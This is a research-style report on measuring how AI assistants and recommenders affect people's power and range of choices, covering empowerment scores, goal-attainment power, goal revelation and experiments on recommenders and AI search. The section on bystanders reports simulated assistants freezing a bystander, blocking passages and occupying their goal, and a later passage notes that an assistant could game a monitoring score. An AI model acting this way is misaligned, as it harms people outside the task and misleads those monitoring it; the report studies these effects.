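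A double-blind study of 18 people compared this assistant with an untrained version of the same model that was limited to short suggestions. Each person worked on a programming problem for 15 minutes with each assistant.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
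| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

In a separate test, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Its success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with the trained assistants than with assistants trained only to continue the programmer's code.

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less. Whether they gained influence is less clear, because predictability only sets an upper limit on effective empowerment, and the study did not estimate how much influence each participant had. Also, a language model, not the programmer, judged what was predictable, and a continuation that most programmers would write may not be the one this programmer had in mind. An assistant trained this way could therefore nudge people towards conventional solutions and leave them only the decisions that the model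 classifies as unpredictable.

### When helping one person costs another

All these assistants served one person with nobody else around. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals on a grid of 25 squares with boxes and walls in the way, and each goal reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant learned to help the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant power and counted those in which the bystander lost influence.

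| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal. In others it built a narrow passage and blocked it. When it could freeze the bystander for three steps, it did so repeatedly if the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to serve. The empowerment-maximising assistant already modelled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

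The percentages include every loss, however small, and depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would not help the user. The researchers count this as a loss of influence because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out. If the baseline were having no assistant, there would be no loss.

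Among assistants that could freeze people, switching the objective from inferring the user's goal to maximising the user's empowerment cut the rate from 96 to 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 more layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's influence. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the assistant had to know what actions the bystander could take.

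### Why the scores do not add up

Adding two people's scores may work on a small grid, but a society's total would be misleading. A staircase light can have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, either of which turns it on or off. If two people each control one switch, each can decide whether the light is on as long as the other leaves their switch alone, so each has 1 bit. The sum is 2 bits, but the light has only two states, so together they can control at most 1 bit. If one of them flips their switch at random, the other has no influence over the light.

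One person's score therefore depends on what everyone else does. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) account for this by treating other agents' actions as interference in the link between an agent's actions and its future. In one simulation, two motorised pendulums joined by an elastic cord each tried to maximise their own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum swung upright and held the weaker one back. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could get upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum did. In another simulation, 99 members of a flock acted to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's score rose, but the other members gave up their freedom to choose their own direction.

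A sum also hides who gains and who loses, and the logarithm makes this worse. Suppose one person goes from eight possible outcomes to sixteen, while another goes from two to one. The first gains 1 bit and the second loses 1 bit, so the total is unchanged even though the second person no longer has any choice.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises earlier work on empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, and how to combine several people's scores. Its alternative measures each person's goal-attainment power, which is how many possible goals they could reach and how reliably, then combines these measurements according to explicit principles of fairness.

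## Can a measure count the goals people could reach?

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, released in August 2026, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham define goal-attainment power, a count of the goals a person can reach. They designed it for AI systems to maximise, but it can also be used to score a person's situation before and after an assistant is introduced. Like Foster's effective freedom, it covers everything a person might want, so nobody has to know what the person actually wants.

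### How the score works

A goal here is a condition that the world either meets or doesn't, such as Jill having a job as a civil engineer. Heitzig and Potham start with a numerical version of Sen's capability. For each goal, *C* is the chance that Jill would reach it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. *C* is 1 once the goal holds and 0 if she can no longer reach it. In any other situation *s*, it is the average of its values in the situations *s*′ that might come next, multiplied by a discount factor *γ* slightly below 1:

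C(s) = *γ* × the average of C(s′)

Suppose each step is a year, *γ* is 0.9 and success is certain. If engineering takes four years of training and primary teaching takes one, *C* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, for engineering and 0.9 for primary teaching. A heavy discount therefore favours goals that people can reach quickly.

Jill's individual power combines these numbers over all the goals on a list:

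I = log₂ Σ C(g)^*ζ*

The exponent *ζ* (zeta) controls how much reliability matters. If Jill can reach *k* goals for certain and no others, her power is log₂ *k* whatever *ζ* is, so four certain goals give 2 bits. If *ζ* is 1 and there is no discount for delay, the sum inside the logarithm is Côté's accessibility total. So this measure, unlike empowerment, can register the effect of a recommender placing an occupation on the fortieth page, as long as the calculation allows for Jill giving up before she gets there.

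Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for *I* from seven axioms. Four of them together imply a sum over goals:

1. The score depends only on the chances, not on which goals they belong to.
2. Raising any chance raises the score.
3. A goal with the same chance in two situations does not affect how the two compare.
4. Adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing.

The fifth axiom requires the score to rise when some chance of success moves from a harder goal to an easier one, so *ζ* must be greater than 1. Under the sixth, delaying every goal equally cannot change a ranking, so *C* can only enter the formula as a power. Under the seventh, a person's power adds up across unrelated parts of life, which requires the logarithm. For example, four certain choices of job and two certain choices of flat make eight combinations, and log₂ 8 is 3 bits, the sum of 2 bits for the job and 1 bit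 for the flat. The formula for *C* has a weaker basis, because six further axioms only narrow it to a family of formulas, from which Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest.

The first axiom has the same drawback as Pattanaik and Xu's assumption that all single options offer equal freedom. At the same odds, losing engineering lowers Jill's score exactly as much as losing nursery teaching would, even if she has wanted to build bridges since childhood.

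### How losing goals can raise the score

Suppose Jill would have a 50% chance of getting into each of four occupations if she tried. With *ζ* at 2 and no discount, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, so her power is 0 bits. A placement service then guarantees her a post in either primary or secondary teaching but closes off engineering and nursery teaching. The sum is now 2 × 1² = 2, so her power has risen to 1 bit even though she can reach only half as many goals.

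| *ζ* | Four goals, even chance of each | Two certain goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1.5 | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | −1 bit | 1 bit |

The full definition also requires that every situation already meet at least one goal on the list. That adds 1 to both sums, so at *ζ* = 2 the scores become 1 bit and 1.58 bits, in the same order.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the work, compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. If each toss leads to one of two outcomes, the person can aim at any of four outcomes but has only an even chance of getting it. In both cases the person makes a single either-or choice, and their empowerment is 1 bit. The two certain outcomes may still be preferable, because the person knows which outcome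 will follow from their choice and can make plans that depend on it.

This supports a *ζ* above 1 but doesn't establish how far above. Heitzig and Potham justify the value 2 mainly by symmetry. With four possible outcomes, someone who can bring about any of them scores 2 bits, and someone who will get the same outcome whatever they do scores 0. If a fair lottery picks the outcome and the person has no say, the score is 2 × (1 − *ζ*), which is −2 bits when *ζ* is 2, the exact negative of the score for full control. This symmetry has little to do with what people lose when their options narrow. Setting *ζ* to 2 also gives the person whose outcome is fixed a higher score than the person facing the lottery, though neither has any control. At *ζ* = 1, both score 0.

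So whether the placement service harmed Jill partly depends on a number the analyst picks. Reporting the score at both 1 and 2 would at least show when the verdict depends on that choice.

The same exponent affects how long a menu should be. Heitzig and Potham ask how many options an assistant should offer a person who makes mistakes, if each option leads to a different goal. If the person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, the best number is 19 ÷ (*ζ* − 1). That is 19 options at *ζ* = 2 and 38 at *ζ* = 1.5, so an adviser who names a few occupations out of hundreds could be increasing Jill's power. At *ζ* = 1 there is no limit, because an extra option always raises the score. At *ζ* = 2, cutting the menu from 19 options to five would raise the person's chance of getting the one they want from 53 to 83 per cent, but would lower the score from 2.4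 bits to 1.8.

### Combining people's scores

A plain sum of bits treats one person's gain from eight outcomes to sixteen as making up for another's loss of their only alternative. Heitzig and Potham replace the sum with

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*)

where the sum runs over people and *ξ* (xi) sets how strongly the total favours those with little power. When *ξ* is 1, each person adds to the sum the reciprocal of the number of certain goals that would give them the same score. In the example, the sum starts at 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 and ends at 1/16 + 1 = 1.0625. The total, *P*, falls from 0.68 bits to −0.09, so the change now counts as a loss.

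The total rises when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, but an individual's score falls when their chances move from an easy goal to a hard one. An assistant that maximised *P* could therefore spread power evenly across a population while concentrating each person's chances on a few safe goals.

With *ξ* at 1, if two people each have two certain goals and one loses a goal, no gain for the other can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham connect this to the idea of minimal individual rights. But gains for several people can outweigh the loss. If two other people each go from two goals to five, the sum drops from 1.5 to 1.4 and the total rises, although the first person has lost their last alternative. Ruling out such trades when *k* other people might gain requires *ξ* to be at least log₂(*k* + 1). For a million people, that is about 20, and the total then depends almost entirely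 on whoever has the least power.

Trades are easier among people who have many options. For *ξ* = 1, Heitzig and Potham calculate that taking one option from a person who has 100 requires giving two to someone else who has 100, or five to someone who has 200.

They also trained a simulated robot to increase a person's power on a small grid. A locked door stood between the person and a goal that the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment included only one simulated person, so it didn't test trade-offs between people.

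### Reaching a goal and influencing what happens

A high chance of reaching a goal doesn't show that the person had much to do with it. Du and colleagues describe a case where heavy objects block someone's way down a hallway. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the other end. If both always work, *C* is 1 either way. Yang and colleagues make a similar objection to measures that check only whether certain states remain reachable, since other people or outside forces might be making them reachable.

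The problem gets worse when goals overlap. Suppose an assistant books the same restaurant for everyone, whatever they ask for, and the restaurant is cheap, quiet, nearby and vegetarian. If those are the four goals on the list, every diner scores 2 bits of goal-attainment power despite having no influence over where they eat.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (November 2026) connect attainment with influence through a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and what then happens. It measures how much an observer would learn from those events about what the person had wanted. Revelation is zero if everyone gets the same restaurant whatever they wanted, and it can be at most log₂ *N* bits if the person is equally likely to have any of *N* goals.

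For goals that exclude one another, they prove a chain of bounds:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence used ≤ empowerment

To derive the floor, suppose the observer always guesses that people wanted what they got. If people usually reach their goals, this guess is usually right, so what happened must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality converts the guess's error rate into a minimum number of bits, which is the floor. For an assistant that books the correct one of two appointments 90 per cent of the time and otherwise books nothing, the floor is 0.53 bits, while revelation is 0.9 bits.

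The middle step holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so events can't contain more information about the goal than about the person's actions. The last step holds because empowerment is the most information about actions that events could contain under any behaviour.

The floor rises with goal-attainment power, so giving people more power guarantees more revelation. The reverse doesn't hold, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with two constructed examples.

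In the first example, a person has three moves, four rooms they might want to enter, and a board of seven switches. A robot controls whether the rooms are unlocked and whether the board is on. If it locks the rooms and turns on the board, the person can flip any one of the seven switches or wait at each move. This gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but none of them leads into a room. If the robot opens the rooms and turns off the board, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three moves, or stay out. This gives only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, but the person can reach any of their goals. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the board. Adding switches or moves widens the gap without limit. A careers website that let Jill customise every colour and font but rejected all her applications would be similar.

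The second example is an interface that delivers the wrong goal every time. Suppose the appointment assistant swapped the slots, so that asking for the morning booked the afternoon. An observer who knew about the swap could work out what people wanted as well as before, but nobody would get the slot they wanted.

| Situation | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
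| Switches work, rooms locked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Rooms open, switches off | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Appointment assistant | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% |
| Appointment assistant, slots swapped | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0% |

The last row assumes that people keep asking for the slot they want, so their power depends partly on how soon they notice the swap. The forum post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes a more extreme case, in which an AI gives you a remote control for the universe but "doesn't tell you what the buttons do". The post warns against assuming that a formal measure of empowerment is a suitable target for an AI system.

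Interface designers had already run into this problem. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, noted that shuffling the letters on a keyboard doesn't change how much information each keypress carries into the text. They therefore added a second term to their score, assuming that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. Across 540,000 examples of people typing, steering simulated robots and playing video games, the combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with how well people completed their tasks. So an information score can correlate moderately with attainment if people's confusion shows up in their behaviour.

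Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how closely the quantities agree in situations not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each. In every situation, a simulated person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each also a possible goal. The person took the action most likely to produce the goal. They set *ζ* to 1. The average situation had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of revelation, and the floor was 0.274 bits.

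The situation with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in 58 per cent of environments. The situation with the highest floor, which also has the most goal-attainment power, had the most revelation in 42 per cent. Two unrelated scores would be highest in the same one of 50 situations only 2 per cent of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. But the set-up also favours agreement, because every outcome was something a person might want, so there were no useless switches, and no interface had its outcomes swapped.

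Revelation can also be low because people with different goals behave the same way. In a third of the simulated situations, at least two goals had the same best action. If a hundred goals lead to only two actions, people's behaviour can reveal at most 1 bit about their goals. The same problem would arise if people all typed "what should I study?" into a chatbot, whatever they hoped to get out of a degree.

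### A floor from interaction logs

Goal-attainment power depends on what would happen if people pursued goals they may not have, and logs don't record that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another lower bound on revelation, the *satisfaction floor*, which uses only the goals people did pursue. It also allows goals to overlap.

Suppose an assistant books restaurants, and an analyst lists eight goals that diners might have, such as a cheap meal or a quiet table. For each booking, the analyst records which goal the diner was pursuing and which of the eight the restaurant satisfied. Let *p* be the share of bookings that satisfied the diner's goal, and *K* the average number of goals that a booking satisfied. Then *q* = *K*/8 is the success rate we would expect if the assistant ignored what each diner wanted. The floor measures how far the real success rate is from that:

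floor = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

| Diners who got what they wanted | Goals satisfied by an average booking | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.51 bits |
| 80% | 4 | 0.28 bits |
| 80% | 6.4 | 0 bits |
| 100% | 8 | 0 bits |
| 0% | 1.2 | 0.23 bits |

The floor falls by four-fifths between the first two rows, although diners are just as likely to get what they wanted. The restaurants may simply have improved, so that a place someone chose for its price is now also quiet and close to home. In the fourth row, every restaurant satisfies every goal, so all the diners are happy, but the floor is zero because it no longer matters what they ask for.

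A falling floor therefore doesn't by itself indicate harm. It doesn't prove that revelation has fallen either, because true revelation can be well above the floor. The calculation uses only whether each booking satisfied the goals, not other details such as which restaurant it was. A rising floor can also be a bad sign. The assistant in the last row never gives people what they want, and its floor is above zero because such consistent failure can't be due to chance.

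Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present the floor as a way to monitor the power that users retain. Their example of the swapped interface shows that it can't do this alone, because revelation can be high when nobody reaches a goal. The success rate *p* measures attainment more directly, and comparing it with *q* shows whether people's requests made a difference. In the third row, 80 per cent of diners got what they wanted, but they would have done equally well if the assistant had ignored them. An analyst would learn more from *p* and *K* separately than from the floor.

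These two numbers are hard to get. Logs record what people asked for, which may not be what they wanted, so someone has to label the goals. Access can be a problem too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants, was limited by privacy restrictions to single chat transcripts, which would rarely show whether a person reached a goal that takes months. The formula also assumes each goal on the list is equally common. If engineering becomes so hard to enter that people like Jill stop asking about it, the failures disappear from the log and the success rate goes up.

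Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this score because doing so would corrupt the measurement. For example, a booking assistant could raise its floor by choosing restaurants that satisfied only the diner's stated goal.

### What the measures assume about people

Applying any of this to a real population requires a list of goals, and as with counting options, the result depends on how finely the list divides them. If it includes primary teaching in each of ten districts as separate goals, and Jill is certain of a post in any of them, those entries alone give her 3.3 bits. If engineering and primary teaching are each listed once, and she is certain of a post in either, they give her 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others. They propose treating every possible state of the world as a goal instead, but the score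 then depends on how finely the model divides up the world. They also suggest drawing goals from large language models, which would avoid collecting data about each person. But a list of what people typically want could leave out unusual ambitions, which may be the first that people lose when choices narrow.

The calculation also needs a model of how each person would behave if they had each goal. Heitzig and Potham sketch one in which people act partly from habit and partly from deliberate but error-prone choice, and may be wrong about what others will do. To find Jill's chance of becoming an engineer, the model must predict how long she would search and how she would respond to rejection, even if she has never thought of applying. If the model overestimates her persistence, it will count an occupation she would never find as within reach.

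Her chances also depend on other people's goals. *C* averages over what everyone else might want, so if a popular AI adviser sends most of her year into primary teaching, a calculation that assumes their goals are evenly spread will overstate her chance of getting a teaching post. Heitzig and Potham also mention, without developing the idea, that one could measure a group's power to reach goals its members share. That might matter for goals that people can reach only together, such as keeping a local theatre open.

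Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' results also depend on the simplifying assumptions that a person has one goal at a time, keeps it for a fixed period and can see the full state of the world. These assumptions reasonably describe someone booking a table, but Jill's choice of career could take years, during which her goals might change, and she would never see most of the vacancies.

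## Do recommenders and AI search narrow what people read, watch and hear?

People choose songs, films and articles every day, and the companies that supply them record each choice, so researchers can run experiments on media and shopping that nobody could run on Jill's choice of occupation. Some recommenders have widened the exercised range and others have narrowed it. Several have moved individual and collective range in opposite directions.

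### How a recommender can widen and narrow at once

Suppose a music service has 100 listeners who all listen for the same amount of time. Half play only jazz and half play only folk, so each person's individual range is 1 and the collective range is 2. By chance, jazz gets a few more plays in the first week. The service starts recommending whichever genre is more popular, and everyone spends half their listening time on the recommendations. Jazz fans still hear only jazz, but folk fans now hear equal amounts of both, so their individual range doubles. Jazz now has 75 per cent of all plays, and the collective range has fallen to 1.75.

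When the service retrains on these plays, jazz looks three times as popular as folk, so the service recommends jazz again. These plays seem to confirm the recommendation that produced them. If chance had favoured folk in the first week, folk would now have the 75 per cent. This is a feedback loop, in which a system trains on choices it caused. The loop makes *popularity bias*, the tendency to recommend what is already popular, hard to detect from the service's own records.

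Personalisation can narrow each person's range without narrowing the collective range. Suppose half the listeners play 80 per cent folk and 20 per cent jazz, the other half do the reverse, and the service fills half of each person's listening with that person's favourite genre. Everyone moves to a 90–10 split, so individual range falls from 1.65 to 1.38. The collective range stays at 2 because the two groups move in opposite directions.

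Online shops mostly use *collaborative filtering*, which looks for products with similar purchase histories, as in "customers who bought this also bought". Its suggestions vary with what a person has looked at, but it cannot recommend a product that has little history. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar used a mathematical model and simulations to show that such recommenders could make popular products more popular, even when customers would have rated an obscure one highly. The range of products each person bought could grow while the range bought by everyone together shrank, because the recommender led people to products that were new to them but often led them all to the same ones.

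The model also showed that the outcome depends on the recommender's design. A content-based recommender, which matches products by attributes such as genre, can suggest a song that nobody has played yet. But a company that ran website tests for several hundred retailers told Lee and Hosanagar that only two of them used one.

Collaborative filtering can also narrow each person's range over time. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) simulated users who repeatedly received recommendations from a catalogue of 13,176 films, and found that the films became less varied in content the longer this continued.

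### People who follow recommendations are different

Tien Nguyen and colleagues looked for this effect among real users of MovieLens, a website where people rate films and receive recommendations. According to GroupLens (2014), the research group behind the site, they discarded each user's first 15 ratings and the following three months, then divided the rest into blocks of ten films. "Followers" had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and "ignorers" had never taken any. The researchers used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in a block were.

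Individual range narrowed over time in both groups, but it narrowed less among people who followed recommendations. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that people naturally narrow their viewing as their tastes develop, and that recommendations can slow this. They did not measure collective range.

Users sorted themselves into the two groups, which weakens this comparison. Someone who is curious about films may try more recommendations and also watch a wider range of films, without the first causing the second. In a different setting, self-selection could instead make recommendations appear to narrow choice. In an observational study of Spotify, Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that people's listening was less varied when an algorithm chose the music, and that people whose listening became more varied did so by moving away from the algorithm. The algorithm may have been narrowing their listening,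 or people may use it when they want something familiar and search for themselves when they feel adventurous.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as age or past listening, but not for those they haven't measured, such as curiosity. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because chance determines who receives recommendations.

### What happened in randomised experiments

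Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested Fleder and Hosanagar's prediction on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, the site randomly assigned 1,138,238 visitors to see no recommendations, products other people had viewed, or products other people had bought. The researchers measured how concentrated sales were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally well and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales.

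Both recommenders made sales across the store more concentrated, so collective range fell. The effect was larger for recommendations based on purchases. The store's best-selling narrow product category accounted for 2.2 per cent of sales without recommendations and 5.6 per cent with them, and the top five categories' share rose from 10.0 to 14.5 per cent.

The range of what each person bought showed no clear change, but the test was weak. Most buyers bought a single item during the two weeks, so nearly everyone's purchases were as concentrated as they could be, and the average individual Gini coefficient was about 0.998 in every group. Joint purchases are more informative. People who saw purchase-based recommendations bought across more kinds of product, but the kinds they added were similar from person to person. Each of the five best-selling categories shared customers with about 52 other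 categories on average in that group, compared with about 36 in the group without recommendations.

Lee and Hosanagar also found that unpopular products sold more with recommendations than without, and lost market share only because popular products gained even more. The effective number depends on shares, so it would show narrowing even though more people were buying the unpopular products.

In other experiments, the effect depended on the design. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes two by Matt and colleagues in an online music store. In the first, sales were more varied with bestseller lists, random recommendations or collaborative filtering than with no recommendations, but content-based filtering did not increase variety. In the second, which added other versions of some recommenders, random recommendations increased variety across the store, standard collaborative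 filtering reduced it, and the other recommenders had no effect.

The podcast experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), ran on Spotify in April and May 2019. The analysis covered 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, software chose them using each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

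Personalisation increased podcast plays by 28.9 per cent. Among people who played any podcasts, the average entropy of their categories was 11.5 per cent lower with personalisation. Self-selection may explain part of this difference, because personalisation led more people to try podcasts, and the newcomers may have had different habits from those who would have listened anyway. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system. For this group, entropy fell by 0.07 (using natural logarithms), which means the effective number of categories fell by about 7 per cent.

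Listeners also became 6 per cent more different from one another on the researchers' measure. But each person's own range fell, so their collective range may not have risen.

| Study | Compared with | Individual range | Collective range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* | No recommender, in a model | Can rise | Can fall |
| GroupLens | Users who ignored recommendations | Fell, but by less | Not measured |
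| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | No clear change | Fell |
| Holtz and colleagues | Popular podcasts | Fell | Listeners became less alike |

The results of the two large experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different baselines. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw lists of popular podcasts that steered people of the same age, gender and country towards the same ten shows. Almost any personalised list would make listeners' choices differ more than those lists did.

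Neither experiment tested the feedback loop properly. Spotify fixed its recommendations in advance and hid the shelf once a person had played a podcast. The retailer retrained its software every three days, but on data from the whole site, where about three-quarters of visitors saw no recommendations, so the software had not influenced many of the choices in its training data. The loop could be much stronger if a shop showed recommendations to everyone for years.

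Recommendations can also affect what people choose elsewhere. In the Spotify experiment, the podcasts that people found outside the home page, for instance by searching, were 3.3 per cent less varied (again measured by entropy) in the personalised group. In an experiment with online news, Claussen and colleagues (2019) also found that personalisation narrowed the range of news each person read, even in sections of the site that were not personalised.

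### When search gives an answer

AI search engines find relevant pages and use a language model to write an answer from them, usually with links, so people may read the answer without opening any of the pages. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how such answers affect the range of news people read. It involved 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post* in October and November 2024. Everyone who searched the newspaper's archive saw the usual list of articles, and a randomly chosen group of 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the list, citing up to five articles.

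| | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual range, effective number of topics | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Collective range, effective number of topics | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Share of all reading on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% |
| Readers who encountered any of the widely read topics | 37% | 55% |

Individual and collective range both widened, and readers also had more in common. This was possible because readers took in 82 per cent more information, which added both popular and obscure topics to what they read. Collective range divided by individual range is a rough measure of how much readers differed from one another. It fell from 9.7 to 8.4, so readers became more alike, but each reader's range grew enough that collective range still widened.

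The increase in individual range depends on counting an answer as read if it appeared on the screen. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, individual range did not differ significantly between the groups, although collective range was still wider with AI answers. They inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited, not from its text. Every article came from one newspaper, so the experiment could not show whether people would read fewer publishers.

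People visit fewer websites from a Google search when it shows an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

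The searches with summaries also differed from those without. Google produced summaries for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word, but only 8 per cent of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks when a war ended may need only the date. *Investigating Click Behaviors on Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click rates, states that such data cannot show that the summaries caused the difference in clicks.

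An experiment suggests that Google's AI summaries lead people to click on fewer ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that would have produced a summary, people averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a reduction of 38 per cent. On other searches, the two groups clicked equally often. Agarwal (2026) later put the reduction at 39.8 per cent.

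People who lost the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches and thought information was just as easy to find. They also searched as often as before. In the *Washington Post* experiment, by contrast, AI answers led people to search 29 per cent more often and open slightly more articles overall.

People can click on fewer search results without visiting a narrower range of websites. When Agarwal and Sen removed the summaries, the three highest-ranked results gained the most clicks, so the summaries had mainly been drawing people away from sites that were already prominent. Determining whether the range narrowed would require data on how the remaining visits were distributed across sites.

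### Where the remaining visits go

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to an outside website in 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google searches. The comparison is imperfect because people use ChatGPT for many tasks that need no website, and a session can include several questions.

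Pooled across households, visits from ChatGPT were spread more widely across sites than visits from Google. Shi and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each site's share of visits and adding up the results. Their figures correspond to about 180 equally visited sites for ChatGPT and about 50 for Google. Google sent a larger share of its visits to very large sites such as Reddit and Amazon, while ChatGPT sent a larger share to reference works, academic publishers and online tools.

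Individual households did not visit a wider range of sites through ChatGPT. With a minimum of one or two visits from each service in a week, the researchers detected no difference in concentration. With a minimum of five, ChatGPT visits were more concentrated. Different households seem to have returned to different specialist sites, which made the collective range wide. But these figures cover only the visits that still took place, and three-quarters of households that used ChatGPT never reached an outside site from it.

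In the same data, between 20 and 30 weeks after households began using ChatGPT regularly, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39 per cent of the earlier average. But self-selection complicates this comparison, since households chose when to start. They may have been looking for a job or beginning a project, and their searches might have fallen anyway once they finished. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change that households did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Existing users who gained access used ChatGPT more, but their conventional searches did not detectably change overall. Households that had searched little before, however, cut their searches by 36 per cent. The results from the two comparisons are compatible, since starting to use ChatGPT is a bigger change than gaining one more feature.

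When websites lose visitors, people can also end up with less to read. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia with editions in other languages that Google's summaries were less likely to have affected. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports the estimated loss as about 5 per cent of visits from search engines, and notes that Google disputes the measure. Over a year, the loss would come to about 1.2 billion visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn of another feedback loop, in which summaries depend on websites but take away the traffic that supports those sites. If publishers close as a result, readers will have fewer options.

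### How concentrated are the cited sources?

An AI engine writes its answer from the sources it cites, so those sources influence even people who never click. The evidence does not show that AI engines in general rely on fewer sources than ordinary search. In Pew Research Center's data, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15 per cent of the sources listed in Google's AI summaries and 17 per cent of those in its ordinary results. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that every AI engine it tested spread its citations slightly more evenly across websites than traditional search engines did.

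That second comparison covers all the answers together. In the same study, a single AI answer linked to 4.3 pages on average, compared with 10.3 for a page of traditional results, so each person saw a shorter list. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) counted an average of 17.8 links per question for ChatGPT and 4.5 for Microsoft's Copilot, and warns that measures of source diversity partly reflect how many links a company chooses to show.

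AI search engines differ from one another much more than Google's summaries differ from its ordinary results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that the 25 most-cited websites supplied 16 per cent of Copilot's citations and 32 per cent of Perplexity's. Among Chinese services, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that 20 websites supplied 70.8 per cent of the citations in Baidu's Wenxin but 20.5 per cent of those in DeepSeek. A fifth of Wenxin's citations went to Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns.

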